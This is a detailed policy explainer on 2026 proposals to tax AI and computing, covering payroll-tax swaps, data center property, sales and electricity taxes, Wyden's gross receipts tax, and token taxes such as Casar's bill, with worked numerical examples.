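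Arnold's argument depends heavily on the size of the tax cut. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate that denying bonus depreciation to AI data centers would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. Divided among more than 150 million workers, that is less than $20 each per year. A compute tax would have to raise many times as much to fund a tax cut that voters would notice.

The effect of a payroll tax cut also depends on who receives the benefit. Suppose the government abolished the payroll tax on the clerk. If competition for workers pushed the salary up to the full $100,000, take-home pay would rise from $76,500 to about $90,000. Arnold needs this outcome, but it would leave the firm with the same reason as before to buy servers. If take-home pay stayed the same instead, the clerk would cost the firm only about $85,000, less than the $90,000 servers. Slowing automation requires this second outcome.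 If Michel is right that workers bear the payroll tax, cutting it would serve Arnold's political purpose well but protect few jobs.

Michel's own institute, Cato, supports that half of the plan. Its *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* recommends cutting income and payroll taxes, but pairing those cuts with spending cuts instead of a tax on AI.

### Ginn's objections and Glock's local version

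Vance Ginn, a free-market economist who runs a consulting firm, accepts that voters could turn against AI if they believe it enriches owners while the government keeps taxing wages. But he argues that only people can pay taxes, so a compute tax would fall on workers through lower wages, consumers through higher prices and savers through lower returns. This is true, but it is equally true of the payroll tax, so it doesn't show which tax does more harm.

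Ginn's objection to hidden taxes is harder for Arnold to answer. Ginn wants citizens to feel what government costs them so that they will discipline politicians, and he would rather tax final purchases openly. Arnold's plan would give voters a visible tax cut and pay for it with a tax most of them never see. Ginn considers the plan dangerous for the same reason Arnold thinks it can win support. Ginn also expects politicians to keep looking for new things to tax as annual federal deficits grow from $1.9 trillion toward a projected $3.1 trillion by 2036. A Congress that short of money might well adopt the compute tax without cutting payroll taxes.

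Ginn's preferred reforms would widen the gap between the clerk's and the servers' taxes in the example. He wants to index capital gains for inflation and then abolish the tax on them. When shareholders finance the servers, tax on dividends and gains is the only tax left on a normal return, so removing part of it would bring the servers' $700 tax closer to zero. The clerk's $23,500 tax would not change unless Congress also cut taxes on work. But Ginn would end special exemptions for data centers, and he cites a projection that sales-tax exemptions in Texas alone will cost nearly $1.8 billion a year by 2030.

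Judge Glock (Judge is his first name), of the Manhattan Institute think tank, replied to Arnold with a more modest version of the shift. Local governments already charge property tax on data centers, and Glock suggested that the money can reduce other local taxes and improve public services. Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers. Bunn and Muresiano, who oppose a compute tax, note that data center revenue helped the county lower residents' tax burden in 2025.

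Glock's version needs no new federal law or definition of compute, and it pays people who live near data centers, who are most likely to oppose new ones. The Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* raises the risk that data centers could go elsewhere if a county taxes them badly, but that risk also gives counties a reason to tax them well. The weakness of Glock's version is that its benefits are local, so a clerk in Ohio who loses a job to software running in Loudoun County, Virginia, gets nothing from lower property tax bills there.

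## Taxing the equipment: chips, data centers and electricity

Loudoun County's property tax covers the computers inside its data centers as well as the buildings. Data centers supplied 38 percent of the county's revenue in 2025, according to The Center Square's *Cautionary advice to governments granting overzealous tax breaks*, and projections for 2026 put the tax on their equipment alone at more than $1.3 billion. Operators report the servers they own each year, and the county taxes the servers' assessed value. Nearby Prince William County has raised its rate on computers and peripherals, which used to be $2.15 per $100 of value. The AI Now Institute's *Tax, Subsidies, and Incentives* recommends that increase as an example for other places. These are already compute taxes in the broad sense, although they apply equally to servers of the same value whether or not they run AI.

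A state or the federal government could go further by taxing chips when companies buy them, the hours the chips run, the electricity they use or the money that data centers earn.

### Taxing chips when companies buy them

States already have a way to tax chip purchases. The seller adds sales tax to the invoice and sends the tax to the state. If an out-of-state seller doesn't collect it, the buyer owes the same amount as use tax. The tax office needs to know only the price. Ramzanali also lists a tariff on AI chips, which importers would pay.

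Most states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, often on the condition that the project meets economic development targets. The exemptions typically cover replacement servers, which data centers need every two to five years, according to Good Jobs First's *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*. The tax break therefore continues long after construction ends. Fortune (2026) cites a Tax Foundation estimate that a $5 billion data center could easily spend more than $1 billion a year on machinery and equipment. At Ohio's 5.75 percent sales tax rate, exempting $1 billion of annual purchases saves the operator $57.5 million a year. Virginia's exemption was worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026).

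Economists and politicians disagree about whether these exemptions are subsidies. *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (Walczak 2026), written for the National Taxpayers Union, defends them as sensible treatment of business purchases. A tax on servers raises the price of cloud services and of whatever cloud customers sell, so the final buyer pays sales tax on a price that already includes tax. Tax specialists call this pyramiding. The defense would be stronger if states exempted every company's computers, but an accounting firm that buys a server for its back office usually pays the tax.

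Some opponents of new AI taxes also want to end the exemptions. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, quoted in Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, would start by "nixing all the subsidies", because demand is strong enough that companies will build data centers without them. By January, Ohio and other states were considering limits on exemptions for future sites, according to Bloomberg Government's *States Begin to Rethink Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026).

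Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wants a federal tax equal to 100 percent of any incentive a state or local government gives a data center, as Bramwell reported in *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide* (2026). If Ohio excused an operator from $57.5 million of sales tax, the operator would owe the federal government the same amount. Ohio would do better to collect the money itself, so the federal tax might raise very little even if it worked as intended.

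Congress could also make chips more expensive by denying data centers bonus depreciation. This would cost buyers about as much as a 2 percent purchase tax, but the Treasury would mostly be collecting the same money sooner.

A company can avoid a purchase tax by installing its chips somewhere that doesn't charge one, or delay it by keeping old chips longer. If the law covers only chips above a certain speed, manufacturers can design products just below that speed.

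### Charging by the chip-hour

A charge per chip-hour would follow use more closely. The operator would file a return stating how many chips ran and for how long. At 10 cents per chip-hour, an operator running 10,000 chips all year would owe $8.76 million.

Under a flat tax per chip, an operator that replaced 10,000 chips with 5,000 that were twice as fast could do the same work for half the tax. A manufacturer could reduce the tax further by selling two processors in one package as a single chip. The government could adjust the charge for speed, but that would turn it into a tax on operations, and Irwin and colleagues found that the number of operations is a poor guide to economic value.

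An operator could also report that busy chips were idle. Auditors could check such reports against electricity use, because a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one. But if they have to read the electricity meter anyway, the government might prefer to tax the electricity.

### Taxing electricity

The budget that Governor Abigail Spanberger signed on June 30, 2026, taxes the electricity that data centers in Virginia consume at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 through June 2028. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) describes it as the first tax of its kind. The tax was part of a compromise that kept the state's sales tax exemption for data centers. An earlier Senate plan would have charged a fee on data centers' diesel generators.

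Utilities collect the tax on their monthly bills, according to BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers*. A data center that generates its own power pays the state directly, so an operator can't avoid the tax by installing gas turbines on its land. The state keeps at most $600 million a year, however much electricity data centers use, and refunds any excess to operators in proportion to what they paid. Revenue reaches the cap when data centers use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. If they used 60 billion, the state would collect $660 million and return $60 million, lowering the effective rate to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour.

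Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, proposed a federal version in August. Her *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* would charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour if they have more than 1 megawatt of power capacity. Leddy reports that Salinas projects the charge would raise $1.76 billion a year, which could go toward affordable housing, public lands, infrastructure and hazardous waste cleanup.

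In a Time op-ed on May 27, three weeks after the Journal's article, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts called for an excise tax on the energy data centers use. She wants a "reasonable" graduated tax, with the largest operators paying the most, according to Particle.news' *Warren Proposes Energy Tax on Data Centers to Fund Worker Protections*. The revenue, along with higher taxes on corporations, capital gains and wealth, would help pay for health care, education, unemployment insurance and worker protections. Broadband Breakfast's *Elizabeth Warren* (2026) gives no rate and suggests that the tax might apply "on a per-kilowatt basis". Kilowatts measure power at a given moment, while kilowatt-hours measure energy used over time, so a charge on kilowatts of capacity would cost an idle data center as much as a busy one of the same size.

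Warren says a single AI data center uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, which is roughly 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Such a data center would owe about $11 million under Virginia's tax and $10 million under Salinas's.

These sums are small next to the cost of the chips. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and draws 1.5 kilowatts around the clock, including its share of the cooling. It would use about 13,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so Virginia's tax would add about $145 to its annual cost. A 5.75 percent sales tax on the same chip would be $1,725, or $575 a year if the chip lasts three years. This helps explain how Virginia could introduce a tax on data centers and still leave the industry with a large net tax break.

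An electricity tax is hard to evade because utilities keep their own records of the power they deliver. Operators can legally reduce what they owe by buying more efficient chips and cooling systems, which people worried about the power grid would welcome. But like a tax on operations, an electricity tax collects less per task as the technology improves, so it is better suited to paying for strain on the grid than to replacing payroll taxes. A scale like Warren's would also give large operators a reason to divide their data centers among separate companies, unless the law treated related companies as one.

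### Wyden's tax on data center receipts

Senator Wyden's proposal, the most detailed federal plan, taxes money instead of equipment or energy. Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, which handles tax legislation. The committee's Democratic staff published his proposal on August 6, 2026, in *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*.

The plan would first withdraw several tax benefits from new data centers, including bonus depreciation. Opportunity zone funds, which offer investors tax breaks for putting money into low-income areas, could no longer invest in these facilities. Real estate investment trusts, which generally pay no corporate tax on income they distribute to shareholders, would lose that treatment for rent from new data centers. The staff expect hyperscalers to spend roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026 and argue that these companies don't need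 encouragement to build.

The Real Estate Roundtable's *Roundtable Weekly* calls these penalties because the plan would exclude one industry from long-standing rules that apply broadly. The objection is fair for bonus depreciation, which firms in any industry can claim on equipment. It is less convincing for opportunity zones, which exist to help poor areas, because data centers create few permanent jobs there.

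The second part is a new tax on the gross receipts of US data centers, at a "low single-digit rate". A gross receipts tax applies to total sales, with no deduction for costs. At a rate of 3 percent, a data center that sells $220 million of computing in a year would owe $6.6 million, whether or not it makes a profit.

The operator would file and pay the tax. The staff define the operator as the party that runs and maintains the data center and can sell its services. The operator is usually the owner, but if a property company owns the building and a cloud company runs it and sells the computing, the cloud company would owe the tax.

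Three kinds of facility would be exempt. The first is internet infrastructure, a term the white paper doesn't define. The second is a company's own small IT department, if it serves the company's workforce and the company doesn't sell AI, cloud computing or similar services. The third is a small local data center, unless it sells services to a hyperscaler.

The staff would also reduce the tax for data centers with older equipment, because they date the start of the current construction boom to the end of 2023. For all but the largest companies, the reduction equals the share of a data center's assets that entered service before 2024, measured by original cost. In the staff's example, a data center has $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, so its tax falls by 20 percent. For most computing equipment, the reduction would not last long. If the $1 million consists of servers,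 the operator will probably replace them by 2028 and lose the reduction.

### When no one sells the computing

Large AI companies often run their own models in their own data centers. Their customers pay for a chatbot, so no invoice shows the value of the computing alone. A company could also sell computing cheaply to a firm it partly owns. Either arrangement would leave too little recorded revenue from computing to base a simple receipts tax on.

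The staff propose a minimum figure for receipts, which they call "deemed" because the law would treat the data center as having earned it. The calculation starts with part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, adds annual expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and then applies a profit markup typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on this figure or on actual receipts, whichever is greater.

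Suppose the year's share of building and equipment costs is $200 million, other expenses are $100 million and the markup is 15 percent. The minimum is then $345 million. An operator pays tax on that minimum if it reports $250 million in sales, and on its actual sales if it reports $400 million. A data center that only trains models for its owner may have no sales, so it would owe tax entirely on the minimum, which makes the receipts tax in effect a tax on its chips, buildings and running costs.

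The minimum would apply to two groups of companies, and Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff suggest possible thresholds for each. A "massive" operator might be a company whose data center assets originally cost more than $25 billion, and the rule would cover every data center it owns, leases or operates. A major payor might be a company that spends at least $2 billion a year on data center services. The rule would cover any data center that provides more than half of its services to that company.

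An AI company that rents its computing could stay below the second test by using 45 percent of several data centers. This would not help if massive operators owned the data centers, because the rule already covers those operators. The staff would also extend the minimum to deals in which a large company controls a data center through financing or guarantees without formally owning it. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, worry that this language could reach almost anyone with a complicated financial arrangement.

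A company's receipts can be above the minimum one year and below it another, so the staff are considering a limited credit for companies that pay tax on the minimum one year and on actual receipts the next.

### Foreign data centers, orbiting data centers and the October draft

The white paper leaves foreign data centers that serve American customers, including those in Canada, for "further consideration", though it has firmer rules for data centers in orbit. The staff want to know how much obstacles other than tax would discourage companies from moving abroad.

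Data centers in space, by contrast, would owe the tax on any services they provide to US customers. If an operator claimed that its satellite was a foreign asset, American customers would have to withhold tax from their payments. The rule could matter in practice, since SpaceX and Blue Origin have proposed orbital data centers by the million, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026).

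The staff had promised draft legislation for the fall, and Wyden released it on October 23. According to the Senate Finance Committee's announcement, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the draft includes the excise tax on operators, and data centers would also lose research and development tax credits. The August paper had not listed those credits, but Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group that supports the tax, had named them as a candidate for repeal in its comments on August 31.

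The announcement gives no tax rate, but it is clearer than the August paper about how the money might be spent. Wyden released the tax draft together with the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which would extend unemployment insurance during downturns, create an allowance for jobseekers such as gig workers, and support people displaced by AI while they retrain. The bill's sponsors include Warren and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader.

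### Three percent of sales, 30 percent of profit

A receipts tax with a low rate can take a large share of profit. An operator with $100 million in sales and a 10 percent profit margin earns $10 million. A 3 percent receipts tax costs it $3 million, or 30 percent of its profit. At a 30 percent margin, the same tax takes only 10 percent of profit, and at a 3 percent margin it takes all of it. Lautz and colleagues show that a 4 percent receipts tax can take 40 percent or even 200 percent of a firm's net income, depending on its expenses.

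Michel, in *Senator Wyden’s AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100 Percent* (2026), estimated the tax's effect in particular places. He used a model from a Tax Foundation (2025) study in which Walczak calculated taxes on a hypothetical stand-alone $1 billion data center in 12 jurisdictions. The data center earns $33 million a year before tax on revenue of $220 million, a 15 percent margin. Once it is established, existing federal, state and local taxes take from 24 percent of that profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, to 80 percent in Santa Clara County, California.

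Michel added a 3 percent tax on receipts, which comes to $6.6 million, or another 20 percent of profit. This raises the total to 44 percent of profit in Charlotte and 100 percent in Santa Clara County. If the profit margin is only 10 percent, the total exceeds 90 percent in eight of the 12 jurisdictions and 100 percent in four.

The Santa Clara figure reflects California's taxes more than Wyden's. California was the only state in the study that charged sales tax on data center equipment, according to the Tax Foundation. Across the 12 jurisdictions, most of the existing tax burden comes from taxes on property, equipment and electricity, which operators owe even in bad years. Taxes on machinery and equipment alone account for more than 20 percent of that burden.

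Michel's method also overstates the new tax somewhat, because he adds the full $6.6 million without reducing the operator's income tax. Businesses can ordinarily deduct excise taxes, and if the operator could deduct this one, its federal income tax would fall by about $1.4 million and the Santa Clara total would be about 96 percent. He also assumes that the operator can't raise its prices. Since Wyden's staff have promised only a low single-digit rate, the tax could be 1 percent, which would add about 7 points instead of 20.

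As Michel points out, the tax would still take a larger share of profit from a less profitable competitor than from a hyperscaler, and the exemption for small local operators wouldn't help a medium-sized company that rents out AI chips. The staff say the tax would fall mainly on the hyperscalers, the companies most able to pay. Hyperscalers would probably pay most of it because they have the largest sales, but that doesn't answer Michel's objection. The October announcement kept the tax and didn't answer it either.

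Supporters can reply that a tax on profit currently misses much of the industry. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. He also cites effective federal rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, Google's parent, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon, compared with a statutory rate of 21 percent. Michel responds that successful investments will eventually produce profits and capital gains, which the government will tax. That is a good reason to wait if the low rates mostly reflect early deductions for equipment, but it is less helpful to a government that needs money for displaced workers before those profits arrive.

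### Video games and ordinary cloud work

A graphics chip does huge numbers of simple calculations at once, whether it is drawing a video game or running a language model. Counting operations or chip-hours doesn't show which it is doing. A tax on all computing above a certain speed could therefore apply to a powerful game console, and would almost certainly apply to a data center that streams games. It would also cover the servers behind email, online shops and payroll software.

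The legal definitions of a data center are just as broad. The Virginia General Assembly defines one as a facility that mainly provides centralized storage, management and processing of digital data. The definition from Wyden's staff starts with a facility that mainly contains electronic equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information. Neither definition mentions AI. Wyden's proposal would exempt a small office server room, but a large data center that streams games would owe the same rate as one that trains chatbots.

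That breadth makes sense if the purpose is to compensate communities for noise and power use, which affect neighbors whatever the servers are computing, but it makes much less sense as a response to job losses from AI.

A law could exempt chips sold for gaming, but AI companies could then connect large numbers of gaming chips and use those instead. The other way to narrow the tax is to base it on how a data center is used. The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced in July, would deny bonus depreciation to "AI data centers", meaning those that devote at least 20 percent of their use to developing or operating AI. Buildings with a gold or platinum rating under LEED, a certification system for energy and environmental efficiency, would keep the tax break.

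Lautz and colleagues point out that the bill doesn't explain how to measure AI use against its 20 percent threshold. A data center might use 15 percent of its servers for AI, but those servers might consume 40 percent of its electricity, so it would be below the threshold by one measure and above it by the other. An operator with several sites could also move AI work between them to keep some just below the threshold. Even with a clear measure, inspectors would have to decide whether AI includes older software such as spam filters and shopping recommendations. To estimate the bill's revenue, Lautz and colleagues had to assume what share of data centers would meet the threshold, and their assumptions ranged from 35 to 70 percent.

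## Taxing the use of AI: tokens and AI services

Tax authorities can tax the sale of AI services without sorting servers by what they run, because a company's invoices already show which sales are for answers from a language model and which are for game streaming or email. Supporters usually call this a token tax, although several of the best-known versions charge a percentage of the price and would hardly need a token count.

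### From a request to a tax payment

Suppose a law firm uses an AI model to summarize contracts. Its software sends each contract to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The provider's tokenizer splits one contract into 8,000 tokens, the model writes a summary of 1,000 tokens, and the billing system records both numbers. If the provider charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million tokens written, the request costs the firm 6.5 cents.

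The provider then calculates the tax. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens comes to 0.45 cents on this request, and a tax of 3 percent of the price comes to about 0.2 cents. Over a year of 100,000 contracts, the firm's bill is $6,500, and the tax is $450 under the per-token charge or $195 under the percentage tax. The provider adds up the tax on all its customers' requests, files a return and sends the money to the Treasury, so the law firm doesn't have to file anything. The government deals with a small number of model providers instead of millions of users, much as it collects the gasoline tax from fuel suppliers instead of drivers.

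### Casar's bill of August 2026

The most detailed American version is H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on August 6 with fellow House Democrats Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California.

The bill would tax companies that develop large foundation models (general-purpose models that other products build on), modify them or sell access to them. According to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation-tracking service PRIA, each company would owe the larger of two amounts every year. The first is 2 percent of the fair market value of the tokens it processes, and the second is 3 percent of what it receives for AI services and for certain transactions with affiliated companies.

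Suppose a company takes in $1 billion from AI services and processes tokens worth $1 billion at market prices. The tax is $30 million based on revenue and $20 million based on tokens, and the company pays the larger amount, $30 million. If it also runs a free chatbot, the tokens it processes might be worth $2 billion. The token amount is then $40 million, and the company owes that instead. The company owes the token amount only when its tokens are worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue.

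Rep. Greg Casar chose the larger of two amounts to stop companies from gaming the definition of a token, but taxing a percentage of the tokens' value already largely prevents this. If a company packs twice as much text into each token, it processes half as many, and each is worth about twice as much, so the tax would barely change. Having two measures is more useful against companies that give tokens away or sell them cheaply to affiliates, though this depends on the wording. His office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) describes the token measure as the value of the tokens companies sell. If that means only paid tokens, the measure would not cover free chatbots.

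The 2 and 3 percent rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent on a measure called U-4, which also counts people who have given up looking for work. Above that level, formulas in the bill raise both rates. The headline unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November, and U-4 is usually a few tenths of a point higher, so the tax would start at its lowest rates.

Unemployment also rises for reasons unrelated to AI. The pandemic pushed it to nearly 15 percent in April 2020, and a tax like this one would have risen with it. The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, but an ordinary recession might not qualify, and AI customers would then face a rising tax while their own sales were falling. The bill would at least spend the revenue on jobs at the same time.

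All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would award competitive grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to provide at least 30 hours a week, health coverage comparable to that of federal employees and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. In a New York Times interview, which also appears as MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Casar compared relying on job training alone to "offering swimming lessons on the Titanic". His bill would still let up to 20 percent of the fund go to federal training programs each year. The bill would also authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2031 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study how AI affects work.

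The bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses. It would apply only to transactions made at least a year after it becomes law.

Economists often prefer a tax on corporate profits because it doesn't penalize companies for using AI. Casar, quoted by Common Dreams, answers that his tax "works even if employers fire workers before AI companies show a profit". That is an advantage while the leading AI companies are losing money. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says the tax will raise little if fears of mass job loss turn out to be wrong. The rate would stay low in that case, but a 3 percent tax could still raise a lot of money if AI sales grew enormously without any rise in unemployment.

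Unions including the American Federation of Teachers support the bill, as does Ramzanali, who listed 34 taxes without recommending any single approach. Ro Khanna of California became a cosponsor on August 20, and Gates endorsed a tax on tokens six days later. The House referred the bill to the Education and Workforce Committee and to Ways and Means, which writes tax law. It will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

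### Amodei's 3 percent and Cuban's 50 cents

Casar's 3 percent rate matches one that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested to Axios in 2025, when he said the federal government could take that share of the revenue from model usage, to be "redistributed in some way". Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, quotes him as calling this a "reasonable solution to the problem", even though it was not in his economic interest. The tax on a $20 monthly subscription would be 60 cents. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei argued that the extreme inequality he expects from AI would "justify a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds", according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

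Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposed a higher rate in April 2026, 10 percent on token charges, which is roughly what employers pay in payroll taxes. He said his company was willing to pay it. Weinberg argues in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* that Congress should put the money in a lockbox and decide later how best to support displaced workers.

In May, the investor Mark Cuban proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens on commercial AI providers, according to Digital Today. He would exempt open-source models and inference that people run on their own devices. Cuban hopes the tax will push large operators to use less energy, and he expects it to raise about $10 billion a year to reduce the federal debt, according to TodayOnChain's *Shark Tank Billionaire Mark Cuban Proposes Federal AI Token Tax*. Raising that much at less than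 50 cents per million would require taxing more than 20 quadrillion tokens a year.

Other politicians were much less careful with units. Tom Steyer, then running for governor of California, proposed "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data" that large AI companies process, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI* (2026). Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator who was running for the US Senate, also described her fee on commercial AI use as a fraction of a cent per token. Even a hundredth of a cent per token is $100 per million tokens. At that rate, the tax on the law firm's 6.5-cent request would be 90 cents. Cuban's maximum rate is 50 cents per million tokens.

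### A fixed charge or a share of the price

Token prices vary widely, mostly with the model's capability. A fixed charge per token is therefore a far larger share of the price for cheap models than for expensive ones, as comparing Cuban's maximum rate with Amodei's 3 percent shows.

| Price per million tokens | Tax at $0.50 per million tokens | Tax at 3 percent of the price |
|---|---|---|
| $25.00 | $0.50 (2 percent of the price) | $0.75 |
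| $2.50 | $0.50 (20 percent) | $0.075 |
| $0.25 | $0.50 (200 percent) | $0.0075 |

The 3 percent tax is higher than the fixed charge only when the price is above about $16.67 per million tokens. For the cheapest model, the fixed charge triples the price.

The fixed charge also affects which model customers buy. Before tax, the $25 model costs 100 times as much as the 25-cent model, but after a 50-cent charge it costs 34 times as much. Some customers would switch to the bigger model, which usually needs more computing per token. That would work against Cuban's hope of saving energy, although the charge would also give every customer a reason to write shorter prompts and ask for shorter answers.

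A per-token tax makes sense if every token does about the same harm. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a July Carnegie Mellon University survey of tax designs, Faivre and Cen (2026) advise that a tax meant to discourage harm should follow the harmful activity as closely as possible. A tax meant to share the gains can follow revenue or profit. The number of tokens doesn't closely track harm, revenue or profit. David Friedman replied to Cuban that a million tokens might be spam or valuable legal analysis (summarized in The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax*, 2026). A tax based on price would at least be higher for the legal analysis if the customer paid more for it.

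As token prices fall, a fixed charge becomes a larger share of the price. Friedman estimated that token prices fell roughly 200-fold a year for two years running. At that pace, a model that costs $25 today would cost 12.5 cents in a year, and a 50-cent charge would go from 2 percent of the price to 400 percent. According to the same newsletter, companies were facing rising token prices in May. Both can be true, since the price of any given level of ability can fall quickly while customers keep moving to newer and more expensive models. A fixed charge would most hurt customers who stay with an older, cheaper model because it is good enough.

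Friedman's argument that cutting the charge in line with prices would make its revenue collapse goes too far. A charge that follows prices is a percentage tax, so its revenue depends on total spending. If prices fall by half and customers use twice as many tokens, the government collects the same amount. Revenue falls only if use grows too little to offset the drop in prices.

The revenue from a per-token tax also depends on whether providers report the reasoning tokens that customers never see. If a model produces 9,500 reasoning tokens and a 500-token answer at $25 per million tokens, the request costs 25 cents. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens comes to 0.5 cents if the provider reports every token, but only 0.025 cents if it reports just the answer. A 3 percent tax on the 25 cents the customer paid comes to 0.75 cents either way.

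### Auditing the tokens and taxing them where customers are

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), the position paper that compared seven taxes on automation, gives the most detailed explanation of how a government might enforce a token tax. Under its proposal, the tax would be a percentage of the customer's token bill, added at the point of sale. At a 10 percent rate, a provider that charges $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents. The tax would exempt AI companies with revenue below a threshold and sales to other businesses.

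Under the proposal, the cloud company that runs the model would be responsible for checking. The law would require it to record token counts along with the usage data it already keeps, while protecting users' privacy. The tax office could then compare the AI company's return with the cloud company's logs.

The checks would have three steps. The cloud company would first try a "black-box" audit, which estimates the number of tokens without looking inside the model. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on the average number of tokens that type of model uses, with separate rates for different languages. This idea comes from Norway, which has taxed oil companies on standard prices. If the standard charge didn't work either, auditors would require the AI company to reveal how the model generated its output.

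The black-box step is difficult because a provider has several ways to cheat. The same text can often be split into tokens in more than one valid way, so a provider could report whichever count suits it. It could also charge customers for an expensive model while secretly running a cheaper one. Irwin and colleagues suggest research on hidden watermarks that reveal the model and the token count, ways to estimate the length of hidden reasoning from questions and answers, and secure hardware that records tokens as the model produces them. Standard rates also need research, because auditors must first know which model a provider is running.

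A tax of 10 percent of the bill may not need most of these token-auditing measures. Tax offices already audit sales revenue, and a company that inflates its customers' bills increases its own tax. Token audits matter more if the government charges a fixed amount per token or sets different rates for different models and languages, as Irwin and colleagues would like. An AI company that owns the cloud also has a conflict of interest. The researchers would apply the same rules to a combined company, so Google, for example, would be checking its own figures.

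Irwin and colleagues argue more convincingly that tokens should be taxed where the customer is, instead of where the servers are. AI companies can run a model in whichever country taxes data centers least, but they can't easily move their customers. A country such as Greece or Argentina could collect tax on the AI its people use, even if it has no large AI company or data center. Irwin and colleagues care about this mainly because they fear that AI will widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

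Taxing tokens by the customer's location would also help with a problem in Wyden's plan, which gives companies a reason to move servers abroad because it taxes data centers in the United States and leaves most foreign ones for later. An American business would pay the same token tax whether its provider used servers in Virginia or in Canada. A Virginia data center serving customers in Argentina would owe no US token tax, so moving the servers abroad wouldn't lower the tax.

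Other countries could face American opposition if they taxed the use of AI, because most of the leading AI companies are American. Irwin and colleagues recall that the United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services. They suggest that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did with its privacy and AI laws.

### Foreign sellers and private machines

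Several critics of Cuban's plan assumed that it would tax American providers but not foreign ones. Friedman called that a subsidy for foreign inference, and the technology entrepreneur Palmer Luckey made much the same complaint on X. The objection is strong against a tax based on the provider's location but much weaker against one based on the customer's. Faivre and Cen note that many countries already make sellers collect consumption taxes on digital services at checkout, and foreign sellers can register and do the same.

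Some businesses would still avoid the tax. A multinational could buy tokens through a subsidiary in a country without the tax and send the results to its American office. Congress could require the American office to pay, as states do with use tax on untaxed purchases, but an inspector would first have to discover the purchase. A low rate would give companies less reason to route purchases abroad.

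The tax rate also affects whether companies would run AI on their own machines. A business that spends $1 million a year on AI services would save $30,000 by avoiding a 3 percent tax, much less than it costs to hire an engineer. If it spends that money on tokens at 25 cents per million, avoiding a tax of 50 cents per million would save $2 million, and running its own model starts to look attractive. The AI Daily Brief warns that large firms would have the best chance of doing this, while small ones would keep paying. Faivre and Cen expect that a sufficiently low tax would not lead many ordinary companies to build their own AI, and they suggest adding a tax on data centers to cover those that do.

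Faivre and Cen point out that a token tax also misses training. A tax based on price partly covers it indirectly, because the provider has to recover its training costs from customers and pays tax on that revenue once the model is on sale. But if a company trains a model only for its own use, there is no sale to tax. Casar's bill might cover that use through the fair market value of tokens, though a model that nobody else can buy has no market price.

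Developers of open-weight models publish the models' numerical settings, so anyone can download and run them. When a cloud company runs such a model and sells access, a tax can apply to that sale like any other. An insurer that downloads the model and runs it privately is harder to tax. Cuban's exemption for open-source models would let the insurer avoid the tax by choosing a free model, even if that model replaced the same claims clerks a paid one would.

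Casar would tax the insurer only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This raises the old robot-tax problem of proving which jobs a machine replaced. If the claims department shrank through retirements, the insurer could say that the model had only helped the remaining clerks. The rule spares researchers and hobbyists who use open models, but it makes the tax much harder to enforce against employers.

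### What counts as a token, and what counts as AI

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office who now leads the American Action Forum think tank, thinks a token tax fails for a more basic reason. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," he told Bloomberg Government. He asked how anyone could identify a single token when companies can divide and rearrange digital things in endless ways. According to Leddy, Casar's bill defines tokens as discrete units of data, a phrase that on its own could also describe a character in an email.

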